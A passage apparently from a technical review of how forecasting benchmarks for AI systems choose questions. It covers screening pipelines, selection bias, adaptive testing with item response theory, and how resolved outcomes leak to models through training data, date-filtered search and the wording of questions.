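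4. Separate agents rated each question for quality, clarity and whether an AI system could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three went through. The quality check asked whether more research should change the forecast, and whether two good forecasters could differ by at least 20 points.
5. Software grouped similar questions and a language model removed duplicates, which left 1,499, or about 11% of the candidates.

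The pipeline checks for all the advance signs, but mostly by asking a model for its opinion, and it doesn't require forecasters to disagree by 20 points. This is a weakness because language models did worse than chance when asked which school exercises discriminate better. The set's base rate is 29%, slightly below the 30–70% range that the agents aimed for, so the agents probably overestimated how often things change, as the forecasting models did.

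Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions. They accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro determined the outcomes in January 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert checked 100 outcomes and found that two were wrong and that two other questions should have been annulled. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

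### Testing the set on systems of known skill

Psychologists often check whether a test measures what it should by giving it to groups already known to differ, a method called known-groups validation. Bosse and colleagues used their five language models as the groups. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro always came first and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the samples.

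The comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash reflects research as well as forecasting ability, because Gemini 3 Pro used research by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used research by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When both models in a pair used the same research, GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by 0.006 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.014. Both gaps held in at least 99% of the resamples. Liptay and colleagues later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,417 of the questions, with the same research and prompt that Gemini 3 Pro had used. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the score from 0.138 to 0.129, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.016 for the improvement.

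In these results, the accepted questions separate stronger models from weaker ones. But the models never answered the 12,574 rejected questions, so we can't tell whether the screening helped. A random sample of the rejected questions might have separated the models almost as well. Running the same models on a few hundred of them would settle this, at least for questions clear enough to resolve.

Known-groups validation also depends on knowing which group is better. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1. That could mean the newer model forecasts worse without web access, or that those questions measure something other than forecasting ability. Questions that distinguish strong forecasters from weak ones may also fail to distinguish forecasters of similar ability. On 1,430 questions from a newer set, FutureSearch found significant differences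 between the agents in only 22 of 36 pairs. The agents ranked second to fifth scored within 0.004 of each other.

Bosse and colleagues also take their subquestion test as evidence that extra research improves forecasts. They call the improvement from 0.141 to 0.132 significant, although it held in only 94.4% of the resamples. The result is also limited evidence for the value of research, because calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008 while refinement got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra research therefore didn't help the model tell likely events from unlikely ones, and recalibrating the original forecasts might have improved the score as much. The researchers also gathered the subquestion material two days later, so it may have contained newer information.

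### Research difficulty and judgement difficulty

Bosse and colleagues distinguish research difficulty, how hard it is to find better information, from judgement difficulty, how hard it is to make a better forecast from the same information. Research and judgement can partly replace each other. A forecaster can look up how often earthquakes occur instead of guessing, or work out what a government will probably do instead of searching for a statement.

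Liptay and colleagues separated the two by testing four models twice, once as agents that did their own research and once with a fixed research summary for each question.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 was the best model when it did its own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better when both had the same material. Choosing questions with hard-to-find evidence will therefore favour Opus, and choosing questions with well-known evidence but an unclear conclusion will favour Gemini.

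A single question can be hard both to research and to judge. In its first attempt at the Brazilian bill question, the Opus agent made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure but never looked for the climate summit, which was a failure of research. In a second attempt it found the summit but still forecast only 35%, which looks more like a failure of judgement. To measure both kinds of difficulty during screening, an organiser could give several models the same summary and see how much they disagree, then let one model do more research and see how far its forecast moves.

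### Choosing questions that one model fails

Picking difficult questions by keeping those that a strong model gets wrong biases the comparison against that model. Suppose systems A and B are equally skilled. Each gives exactly the right probability on a random half of the questions and is 20 percentage points off on the rest, independently of the other. If an organiser keeps only the questions on which A is off, A loses 0.04 per question and B loses an average of 0.02. The bias appears even if the organiser finds A's errors before the questions resolve, by comparing its trial forecasts with those of experts.

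Liptay and colleagues selected 200 questions on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored badly and given varying forecasts, and ran an Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each. The agent's forecast was on the wrong side of 50% in all eight runs for 89 questions, and on the right side in all eight for 36. They used this set to show that the questions were hard but not impossible. Using it to compare Opus with Gemini would put Gemini at a disadvantage, because the questions were selected partly for Gemini's bad scores.

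Many of the questions a model fails simply had surprising outcomes. Expert forecasters examined 130 questions on which the Opus agent either had one of its worst scores or did much worse than Liptay and colleagues' best system, and they found a significant error in the agent's reasoning on only 24.

Screening can also favour the model that does it. FutureSearch originally planned to drop questions with a trial forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were few. Such a filter removes the questions on which the trial model is confidently wrong, so its worst mistakes never count. In *Hindcast*, Qwen3-32B judged whether the Reddit evidence was strong enough to keep a question. When Ye and colleagues tested nine models on the questions that were kept, Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain from searching Reddit, a 23% lower Brier score. It may be better at using evidence than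 the other eight, but the selection also favoured questions whose evidence it had judged strong.

Organisers can avoid both biases by screening with several models that they don't intend to rank.

### Informative questions and representative ones

A set of questions can separate systems well and still be a poor guide to which one to use. Bosse and colleagues want performance on their questions to reflect performance on real forecasting tasks, but they also ask for events whose probabilities are not close to 0% or 100%. Banks assessing whether borrowers will default and governments preparing for pandemics mostly need forecasts of unlikely events.

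An average Brier score already gives rare events little influence. Paleka and colleagues consider a set in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.149. Predicting every 5% question perfectly improves that only to 0.125, about the same effect as reducing the Brier score on the 50% questions by a fifth. Screening out the 5% questions would remove even this small reward for predicting rare events.

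Screening also changes the mix of topics. Wang and colleagues' models averaged 63.2 on the Brier Index for health questions but only 49.1 for culture, slightly worse than an uninformed guess. On geopolitics, research helped little or made the forecasts worse on average, so an organiser who kept only questions with large research gains would lose many of those that governments care about.

A few questions on one topic can also account for much of the gap between two models. On the 34 geopolitics questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. These questions make up 2% of the set but account for about 30% of Opus 4.1's overall lead.

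There is some evidence that skill on screened questions carries over to others. FutureSearch developed its forecasting agent mostly on its own resolved questions, and reported that the agent then placed first among 163 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. But the tournament's questions were also short-term and mostly about current news, so the result is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to rare events or long horizons.

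An organiser can ask all the informative questions and still get a representative score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate questions look informative. The organiser asks all 200 and a random 100 of the other 800, and counts each of those 100 eight times. If system A is better by 0.02 on the informative questions but worse by 0.007 on the others, it is ahead on the informative questions alone. In the weighted average it is behind by 0.0016, which is the expected result if both systems had answered all 1,000. The score remains proper because the weights don't depend on the outcomes. However, the margin of error is wider, because any luck on those 100 questions also counts eight times.

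## Adaptive question selection

Organisers usually choose all the questions before any system answers. With adaptive selection, they choose each system's next questions based on its earlier results. Some university admission tests work this way. If a candidate has answered several hard questions correctly, an easy one would reveal little, so the computer skips it.

### The standard algorithm

Computerised adaptive testing needs a bank of questions with known difficulty and discrimination, which examiners estimate from earlier respondents' answers. The computer then follows four steps:

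1. Start from a prior, an initial assumption about the respondent's skill. This is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Ask the unused question with the most Fisher information at the current skill estimate, meaning the one whose answer should narrow the estimate most.
3. Mark the answer and update the estimate.
4. Stop if the standard error is below a set limit. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

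With the two-parameter logistic model and this prior, the most probable skill is the θ that satisfies

θ = Σa(X − P).

The right side is how strongly the answers pull the estimate, and the left side is how strongly the prior pulls it back towards zero. The prior adds 1 to the total information, so the standard error is 1 before any questions are answered.

Suppose the bank has four questions. The last three columns show how informative each question is when the computer makes its choice.

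| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Step 1 (skill 0) | Step 2 (skill 0.52) | Step 3 (skill 0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | asked | asked |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 | asked |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The computer asks A first. The system answers correctly, which raises the skill estimate from 0 to 0.52 and lowers the standard error from 1 to 0.75. The computer asks B next. B discriminates better than C, so it is still more informative, even though C's difficulty almost exactly matches the new estimate. The system gets B wrong, so the estimate falls to 0.31 and the standard error to 0.63. The computer then asks C, because D has become too easy. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.58 and lowers the standard error to 0.57. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take about eight more questions as informative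 as A was at the start.

In practice, test designers add safeguards. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) pick each question at random from the five most informative and ask between 30 and 500 questions. Designers also limit how often any one question appears, because a question stops measuring what it used to once it circulates among candidates (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

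### Adaptive tests for human forecasters

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) looks for good human forecasters by adaptively selecting cognitive tests, such as number series and visual puzzles, instead of forecasting questions. These tests give a score immediately. The paper treats each whole test as one question in an item response model.

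In the first study, 170 people took the tests and made 15 forecasts each. In the second, 1,194 people made 36 each. People with higher estimated skill on the tests made smaller forecasting errors, with correlations of −0.71 in the first study and −0.67 in the second. A plain average of the test scores correlated almost as strongly with the errors in the first study (−0.70).

The researchers tried out adaptive selection by replaying the results of 146 people from the first study, using test properties estimated from the second. The correlation with forecasting accuracy was above 0.5 after one test. It levelled off after about 60 minutes of testing, so an organiser could leave out the last 30 minutes.

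Little of this saving came from adapting the tests to each person. The computer chose the tests in much the same order for everyone, and Merkle and colleagues suggest that a single fixed order might be enough. A fixed selection of tests that took 17 minutes instead of 103 still had a correlation of −0.61. Most of the tests also revealed more about weak forecasters than about strong ones. The correlations were measured in people, so they may not hold for AI systems.

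### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

Adaptive selection has produced larger savings on AI benchmarks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated question properties from the answers of 102 language models, then tested six other models at many points during training. In the table, rank error is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that measure the same ability. Fluctuation is how much a model's score jumped around during training. Lower is better for both.

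| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT skill | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT skill | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions did almost as well as 500 random ones scored by the share answered correctly. With 500 questions, nearly all the improvement in rank error came from scoring with item response theory (IRT), while the steadier scores came entirely from adaptive selection. Adaptive selection also reduced the average number of mislabelled questions in a 100-question test from MMLU to 0.01, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

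Li and colleagues used answers from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, their adaptive test needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions. Its skill estimates differed from those based on all the questions by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. But the test was set to stop at a standard error of 0.1, which implies an average error of about 0.08, so the actual error on HellaSwag was about twice what the stated precision implied. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the average error was 0.064, in line with the target.

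Li and colleagues also report that rankings based on IRT skill are more stable than rankings based on the share correct. When they split the WinoGrande benchmark into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.981 using IRT skill and 0.943 using the share correct. On HellaSwag the difference was tiny (0.996 and 0.994). This comparison used every question in each half, so adaptive selection played no part in it.

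A well-chosen fixed set of questions can be nearly as accurate as an adaptive test. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data analysis agent at Meta whose benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They estimated question properties from 287 runs and tested each method on the next 287. With 200 questions, the best adaptive method's estimate of the pass rate on the full benchmark was off by 1.03 percentage points on average. The error was 1.40 points for a fixed set that covered all levels of difficulty and 1.79 for random questions. Meta adopted the fixed set because it was simpler to run.

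*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* is more relevant to forecasting because it adapts the algorithm to scores between 0 and 1, such as Brier scores. It compares rankings from short tests of about 20 questions per model with the full ranking, using a measure that is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. The adaptive test scored 0.75, a fixed set of highly discriminating questions 0.71, and random questions 0.62. Estimating the question properties takes so much work that the method saves work overall only after about 70 model evaluations.

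Adaptive selection saves the fewest questions when systems are nearly equal, as the leading AI forecasters are. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers, notes that separating close models may take almost the full benchmark.

### Why live forecasting is different

Organisers can mark benchmark answers within minutes, but they can't mark a live forecast until its question resolves. Each step of an adaptive test depends on the results of the previous one, so a ten-step test takes 300 days if each question takes 30 days to resolve. Live questions are also new, so organisers have no earlier results to estimate their difficulty and discrimination from.

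Even if outcomes were known instantly, luck would mostly determine which questions a short adaptive test chose. In the earlier example, events have a 70% probability, forecaster A says 70% and forecaster B says 60%. After ten independent questions, B has the better total score 35% of the time. In those cases, the computer would treat B as the stronger forecaster and choose the next questions accordingly.

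A limited search found no published test of adaptive selection on live forecasting questions. Merkle and colleagues mention it as future work for questions that organisers can repeat with different horizons, and expect it to need large datasets. The case for each workaround below therefore rests on calculations and on evidence from other kinds of test.

### Adapting between rounds

An organiser can wait for a round to resolve, see which types of question separated the systems, and ask more questions of those types in the next round. All systems can still answer the same questions, and honest forecasts still get the best expected score. But with four-month rounds, the organiser can adapt only three times a year.

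It also takes many questions to find out which types work best. Suppose every event has a 70% probability and A always forecasts 70%. B's forecasts are ten points too low on economic questions but only five points too low on political ones. Separating A from B takes about 1,050 questions if half are economic and half political, and 659 if all are economic. But the organiser would need about 1,460 questions of each type to establish that economic questions separate them better, which is far more than the roughly 390 questions saved by asking only economic ones.

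Question types are easier to compare when the gap between systems is larger. If B's errors were 20 points and ten points, about 370 questions of each type would be enough. An organiser could compare strong systems with much weaker ones, then ask the leaders the types of question that separate the two groups. This assumes that the same types also separate the leaders from each other, which was not true of the benchmark questions Zhou and colleagues studied.

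The most similar published study is by She and Lin, who estimated question properties in one period and used the estimates in the next. But they reused the same 519 questions, so they didn't have to assume that new questions of the same type would behave like the old ones.

### Adapting on resolved questions

In pastcasting, the outcomes are already known, so a computer can score each forecast immediately. FutureSearch has a set of 1,900 resolved questions from May and June, which agents answer using a frozen copy of the web. Each forecast takes several minutes and costs about a dollar. An adaptive test that asked 200 of these questions instead of all 1,900 would save about $1,700 per agent. But the agent would have to answer them one after another, which would take almost 17 hours at five minutes each. Choosing the questions in batches of 20 would shorten the test, though it would adapt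 less often.

Questions that have already resolved can't test long horizons. FutureSearch points out that a model answering a resolved ten-year question has to forecast as if it were ten years ago, but current models have learned what happened since. Recent outcomes may also leak to models.

Luck affects estimates of a question's discrimination even when answers are marked instantly. An algorithm that selects the questions with the highest estimated information will tend to pick those on which the stronger systems happened to be lucky.

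### Proxy answers

Organisers could also score forecasts before questions resolve, by their squared distance from a strong crowd forecast, as ForecastBench originally did with open market questions. These scores aren't affected by luck in the outcome, so they can separate two forecasters much faster, but they can also rank a system that copies the crowd above one that knows more.

An organiser can limit the damage from misleading crowd forecasts by using the crowd only to choose questions and scoring the systems on the outcomes. A misleading forecast still wastes some questions, but a system that forecasts more accurately than the crowd gets credit once the questions resolve.

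Logical consistency can be measured without crowd forecasts or known outcomes. FutureSearch's consistency measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents it tested, while Brier scores separated 22. Separating more pairs doesn't make the measure more accurate, because agents can differ in consistency without differing in forecasting skill. The measure would also lose much of its value if every developer corrected inconsistent forecasts before submitting them. When FutureSearch made such corrections, Brier scores improved for all nine agents, and significantly for four.

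*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) has already used this kind of marking with adaptively generated forecasting questions. It uses one language model to analyse another's answers and reasoning, then write new questions to expose contradictions. For instance, a model contradicts itself if its probability that two events both happen differs from its probability of the first times its probability of the second given the first.

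The method is designed to find weaknesses, and its scores depend heavily on which model writes the questions. GPT-4o had an inconsistency score of 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote them and 0.33 when Llama 3.1 70B did. Ranking systems this way would require using the same question writer for all of them, and even then some systems might get harder questions than others.

### When newer systems outgrow the question bank

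Question properties estimated from older models may not fit newer ones. Hofmann and colleagues explain that when a new model is better than all the models used to build the question bank, the computer quickly moves to the questions that none of the older models answered correctly. These all have the same estimated difficulty, so the estimates can't be used to choose the one that best suits the new model.

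Li and colleagues measured the effect on ARC, a benchmark of science questions. They estimated question properties from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated skill was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by date. Ling and colleagues add that random questions can remain competitive with more complex selection methods when new models are much stronger than the old ones.

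Estimates of discrimination may go out of date faster than estimates of difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that selecting questions by difficulty alone worked best when question properties estimated in one language were used to predict results in another. The finding is about different languages, not different generations of models, but it is a reason to be cautious about old discrimination estimates.

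Re-estimating question properties frequently would help only with enough systems. In 18,000 simulated conditions, Jiang and colleagues found that the estimation methods able to handle large benchmarks could give unreliable results when there were few models or their skills were not normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 respondents too few to recover question properties well. Prophet Arena's published evaluation had only 23 systems.

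Old estimates can still be good enough for systems that change gradually. She and Lin's fixed set also worked for five other families of agents without new estimates.

### Different questions for different systems

A fully adaptive test gives each system its own questions. In Li and colleagues' tests, two models shared only 11% to 23% of their questions. On a benchmark, the item response model can put such results on one scale because each question's difficulty is known.

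When adaptive selection gives two forecasting systems different questions, the systems also face different luck in how those questions resolve. For A and B in the 70% example, each system would have to answer about five times as many questions as it would if both answered the same ones, so adaptive selection would have to make each question five times as informative just to compensate. Subtracting the market's score from each system's score would recover part of the lost precision.

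Organisers can keep the benefit of shared questions by adapting question selection for the whole group rather than for each system separately. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* stops testing models once their order is clear and continues with pairs of neighbours in the ranking whose order is still uncertain. In a forecasting version, both systems in an uncertain pair would get the same new questions.

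### Choosing questions where the leaders differ

An organiser who tries to separate the leaders by choosing questions on which their scores have differed most can mistake luck for skill. Suppose A and B are equally skilled and have answered 100 resolved questions. A did better by 0.1 on 55 of them and B did better by 0.1 on the other 45, so A leads by 0.01 on average. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, happens 37% of the time by chance. If the organiser keeps only the questions on which the higher-ranked system did better, A's average lead grows to 0.1. A new version of A that makes similar forecasts would also do well on those 55 questions, which would seem to confirm that they measure skill.

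Choosing questions on which the leaders' forecasts differ increases the role of luck, though it doesn't favour either system if the questions are chosen before the outcomes exist. In the earlier example, two systems forecast 40% and 60% for a 50% event, so they are equally wrong. Over 100 such questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of 0.02, which is larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench. If the systems forecast 49% and 51%, it would be 0.002. A paired test accounts for the extra noise, but a leaderboard that shows only averages does not.

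Highly discriminating questions can also mislead for reasons other than luck. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* chose the most discriminating questions using models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then used them to rank three models from other developers. The ranking was perfect in five of nine comparisons but roughly reversed in the two that used TruthfulQA, and nothing in the results showed that the method had failed. Adaptive selection still gave mostly correct rankings in those two comparisons. In forecasting, luck in how events turn out adds to this problem.

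Organisers can keep luck out of the ranking by choosing question types using one set of outcomes and ranking the systems on another. They also need a stopping rule that allows for repeated checks. If they look for a significant difference after each of ten equal batches and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, two equally good systems will appear different about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Ling and colleagues describe "anytime-valid" methods that let an evaluator check after every result without raising the false-alarm rate. These methods usually need more questions than a fixed-length test, which cancels some of the saving in questions from adaptive selection.

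## Leakage, contamination and their effect on selection

Pastcasting is quick to score because the outcomes are already recorded, but those outcomes also appear in news archives, search results and the training data of recent models. Leakage is any route by which an outcome reaches a system that should not have it, and contamination is leakage through training data. A system that has the outcome scores very well without forecasting, so a selection method can favor questions on which scores differ because of leakage rather than skill.

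### Outcomes in the training data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine language models on 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after every model's training data ended. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Human forecasters scored 0.23 and 0.24, so the older questions were not much easier.

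Each model's scores also got worse at a different date. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 after September 2024, when its training data ends, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 in January 2025. If harder questions were the cause, both models would have got worse at the same time.

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem by telling models to ignore what they learned after a certain date. In this test, the instruction removed only 48% of the gap between older and newer questions. The remaining gap was larger for reasoning models than for the others (0.086 against 0.064), although 98.8% of their written reasoning did not openly mention later events. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to tell whether it remembers the answer.

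*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found no such effect on Polymarket questions. Its four Claude models scored 0.010 to 0.031 worse on markets that resolved before 2025 than on markets that resolved after June 2025. By the study's own dates, the training data of three of these models runs past June 2025, so some of the later markets may also have resolved before that data ended. But the training data of the fourth, Opus 4.1, ends in March 2025, and it also did worse on the older markets (0.211 against 0.183).

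The two results can both be right if models mostly remember prominent events. In the Polymarket data, heavily traded markets were no harder than thinly traded ones before the cutoff, but they were harder after it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the gap remaining after the instruction was 0.111 for geopolitics and 0.010 for business, so an organiser can't assume the same leakage rate for every topic.

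### Unreliable cutoff dates

Organisers usually avoid contamination by asking only about events after a model's stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. A date may also cover only the main training run, not data the developer added afterwards.

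In their example, the researchers asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the city. This isn't proof, because October newspapers had discussed a possible meeting and the model may have guessed.

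Researchers disagree on models' stated cutoff dates. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gives GPT-5.4 a cutoff of September 2024, while Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, give August 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Douven uses August 2025 and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses January 2026. Douven treats questions that resolved after 1 September 2025 as clean, but if the later cutoff is right, some of them may have leaked to Sonnet 4.6.

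An organiser can measure a cutoff instead. FutureSearch did this for three models whose developers publish no date. It asked each model about events from different months, told it to answer "unknown" rather than guess, and used the last month for which it answered correctly as the cutoff. When FutureSearch asked the models for their own cutoffs, two gave dates that were months off and the third didn't answer.

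A model's release date is a safer limit, since its training data can't include anything later. But the software around a model can add newer facts. According to Paleka and colleagues, the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, which took place two months after the model's cutoff.

### Search results that reveal later events

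Many pastcasting studies let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this date filtering in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected roughly 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, and a language model judged how much each page revealed about the outcome.

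| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one strong hint | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41% | 55% |

The judge gave the same rating as human reviewers on 76% of the 134 pages they checked, and most of the disagreements were small.

Four of their examples show how the filter fails. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, it let through a 2017 missile database whose editors had kept adding launches until 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page about NATO was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

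El Lahib and colleagues then gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of Google's pages for 93 questions.

| Pages given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong hints or the answer | 0.108 |

In this test, searching helped only when the pages leaked. The effect is probably close to a worst case, because all 93 questions had at least one page with the answer and the model in the last row didn't have to find the leaks among ordinary pages. Search can also help without leaks. All eight models in Wang and colleagues' study improved with search results that a reviewer had screened for later information.

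Leaks through search favour systems that read more. Suppose three of 100 pages reveal the outcome. An agent that reads five of them at random has a 14% chance of seeing it, and one that reads 50 has an 88% chance. Thorough research is a forecasting skill, but on this question a thorough agent would score well mostly because it found the outcome.

Removing pages with later information still leaves clues in the order of the search results, because a modern search engine ranks old pages partly by what became important afterwards. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, they got an article on how the Electoral College works. The connection between that date and the Electoral College was obscure until the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

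### Questions that give away their own answers

A question can leak its outcome by being in a set of resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", written in 2021 and used in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was No. A system that knows the test date can infer the answer without knowing anything about her health.

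At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined, and at least 10% in another, had answers that followed from the date in this way. Organisers can prevent this by using only questions for which every possible outcome could have been verified by the test date. This also removes the early-resolution bias in live scores.

Questions that a language model writes from later news articles can also hint at their answers, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is Yes. To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions and gave it no news. On four-option questions from one dataset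 of this kind, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%, it was right only 55% of the time for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

Screening can create the same kind of clue. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out events when the market already gave the actual outcome a probability near 100%. This removes trivial questions, but any event still in the set with a near-certain market forecast is more likely to have been an upset. Dropping every event with a near-certain forecast, whatever the outcome, would avoid this clue.

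### How pastcasting benchmarks try to seal the past

Searching a copy of the web from the time of the question is safer than searching today's web. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gives each of several hundred resolved questions its own frozen collection of tens of thousands of web pages, and reports results comparable to those from live questions with ordinary web access.

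The third edition, FutureSearch's BTF-3, now has 2,386 questions. Each has its own cutoff date, and the server blocks any later document. But the search tool begins with a live Google search, then drops every page that isn't in the frozen collection. The agent can't read later pages, but later events can still affect the order of the pages it sees.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by ranking archived pages with a simple word-matching method whose statistics come only from documents published before the forecast date. The archive has about 20 million news pages, each captured before that date. The agent can also search the live web for sources the archive missed. A language model first reviews those pages without seeing the question or its answer, and it withheld 16% of more than 300,000 pages.

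This review lets few leaks through, but an agent reads many pages. When Wang and colleagues repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning effort, they found 14 that the first review should have withheld. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 reviewed pages has about a 20% chance of seeing at least one with later information, though most of that information may be irrelevant to the question. The review also withholds pages whose date is unclear, so agents lose some legitimate evidence.

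*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a benchmark with a different filter that takes both the question and its answer as input. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter once withheld a prediction of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction was right. A filter like this can remove good evidence because it points to the right answer, and so penalise the agents that find it.

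Other benchmarks do not use the live web. *FutureSim* (2026) gives agents 7.4 million news articles, released day by day, and blocks web search and download commands. *Forecast-Dojo* uses 18.8 million articles but relies mainly on the publication or modification date stated on each page. The date on which someone captured the page is safer, as the NATO example shows.

Even a perfectly sealed archive controls only what a system can look up. It does nothing about what a model learned in training.

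### How leaks change a question's apparent discrimination

Suppose strong systems average a Brier score of 0.14 on clean questions and weak systems average 0.18, while any system that has access to the outcome scores 0.02. If an organiser measures discrimination by the gap between the two groups, the result will depend heavily on which systems have that access.

| Systems that know the outcome | Strong systems' score | Weak systems' score | Apparent advantage of strong systems |
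|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Only the strong ones | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Only the weak ones | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| All | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

When only the strong systems know the outcome, a question looks four times as discriminating as a clean one, but most of the gap comes from training dates. This case is probably the most common, because newer models tend to be better and to have later training data. Among the eight single-model agents on the BTF-3 leaderboard, the rank correlation between a later cutoff and a better score is about 0.86. FutureSearch looked for leaked outcomes in the forecasts of the agent with the latest cutoff and found none, so this correlation is not evidence of contamination. But because of it, an item response model fitted to these systems would not easily separate knowledge of an outcome from skill.

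Questions appear to discriminate most when their outcomes are surprising and have leaked. In the earlier example, an event has a 10% chance, and skilled systems forecast 10% while unskilled ones forecast 30%. If the event happens, the skilled systems normally score 0.32 worse than the unskilled ones. If the skilled systems know the outcome and forecast 90%, they score 0.48 better. Unusually high discrimination on a question with a surprising outcome is therefore a reason to suspect a leak.

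Douven's results show the effect on real questions. Fifteen models forecast 208 Manifold questions without searching. Ten came from large developers, and five were small models that run on a personal computer. Douven averaged the forecasts within each group and compared each group's score on the 208 questions with its score on 94 clean questions, 48 of which were among the 208.

| Group | Brier score, all 208 questions | Brier score, 94 clean questions |
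|---|---|---|
| Large developers' models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Difference | 0.091 | 0.028 |

The gap between the groups is more than three times as large on the full set, almost entirely because the large developers' models do better there. The small models' score is 35.8% worse than the large developers' on the full set and 8.9% worse on the clean questions. When Douven used only the 48 clean questions from the original set, it was 13.4% worse, so the new questions don't explain the change.

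The rankings of the 15 models on the two sets correlated at only 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. Some of this is noise, because 94 questions are few for ranking 15 models and both groups scored worse on the clean questions than a constant 50% forecast would have.

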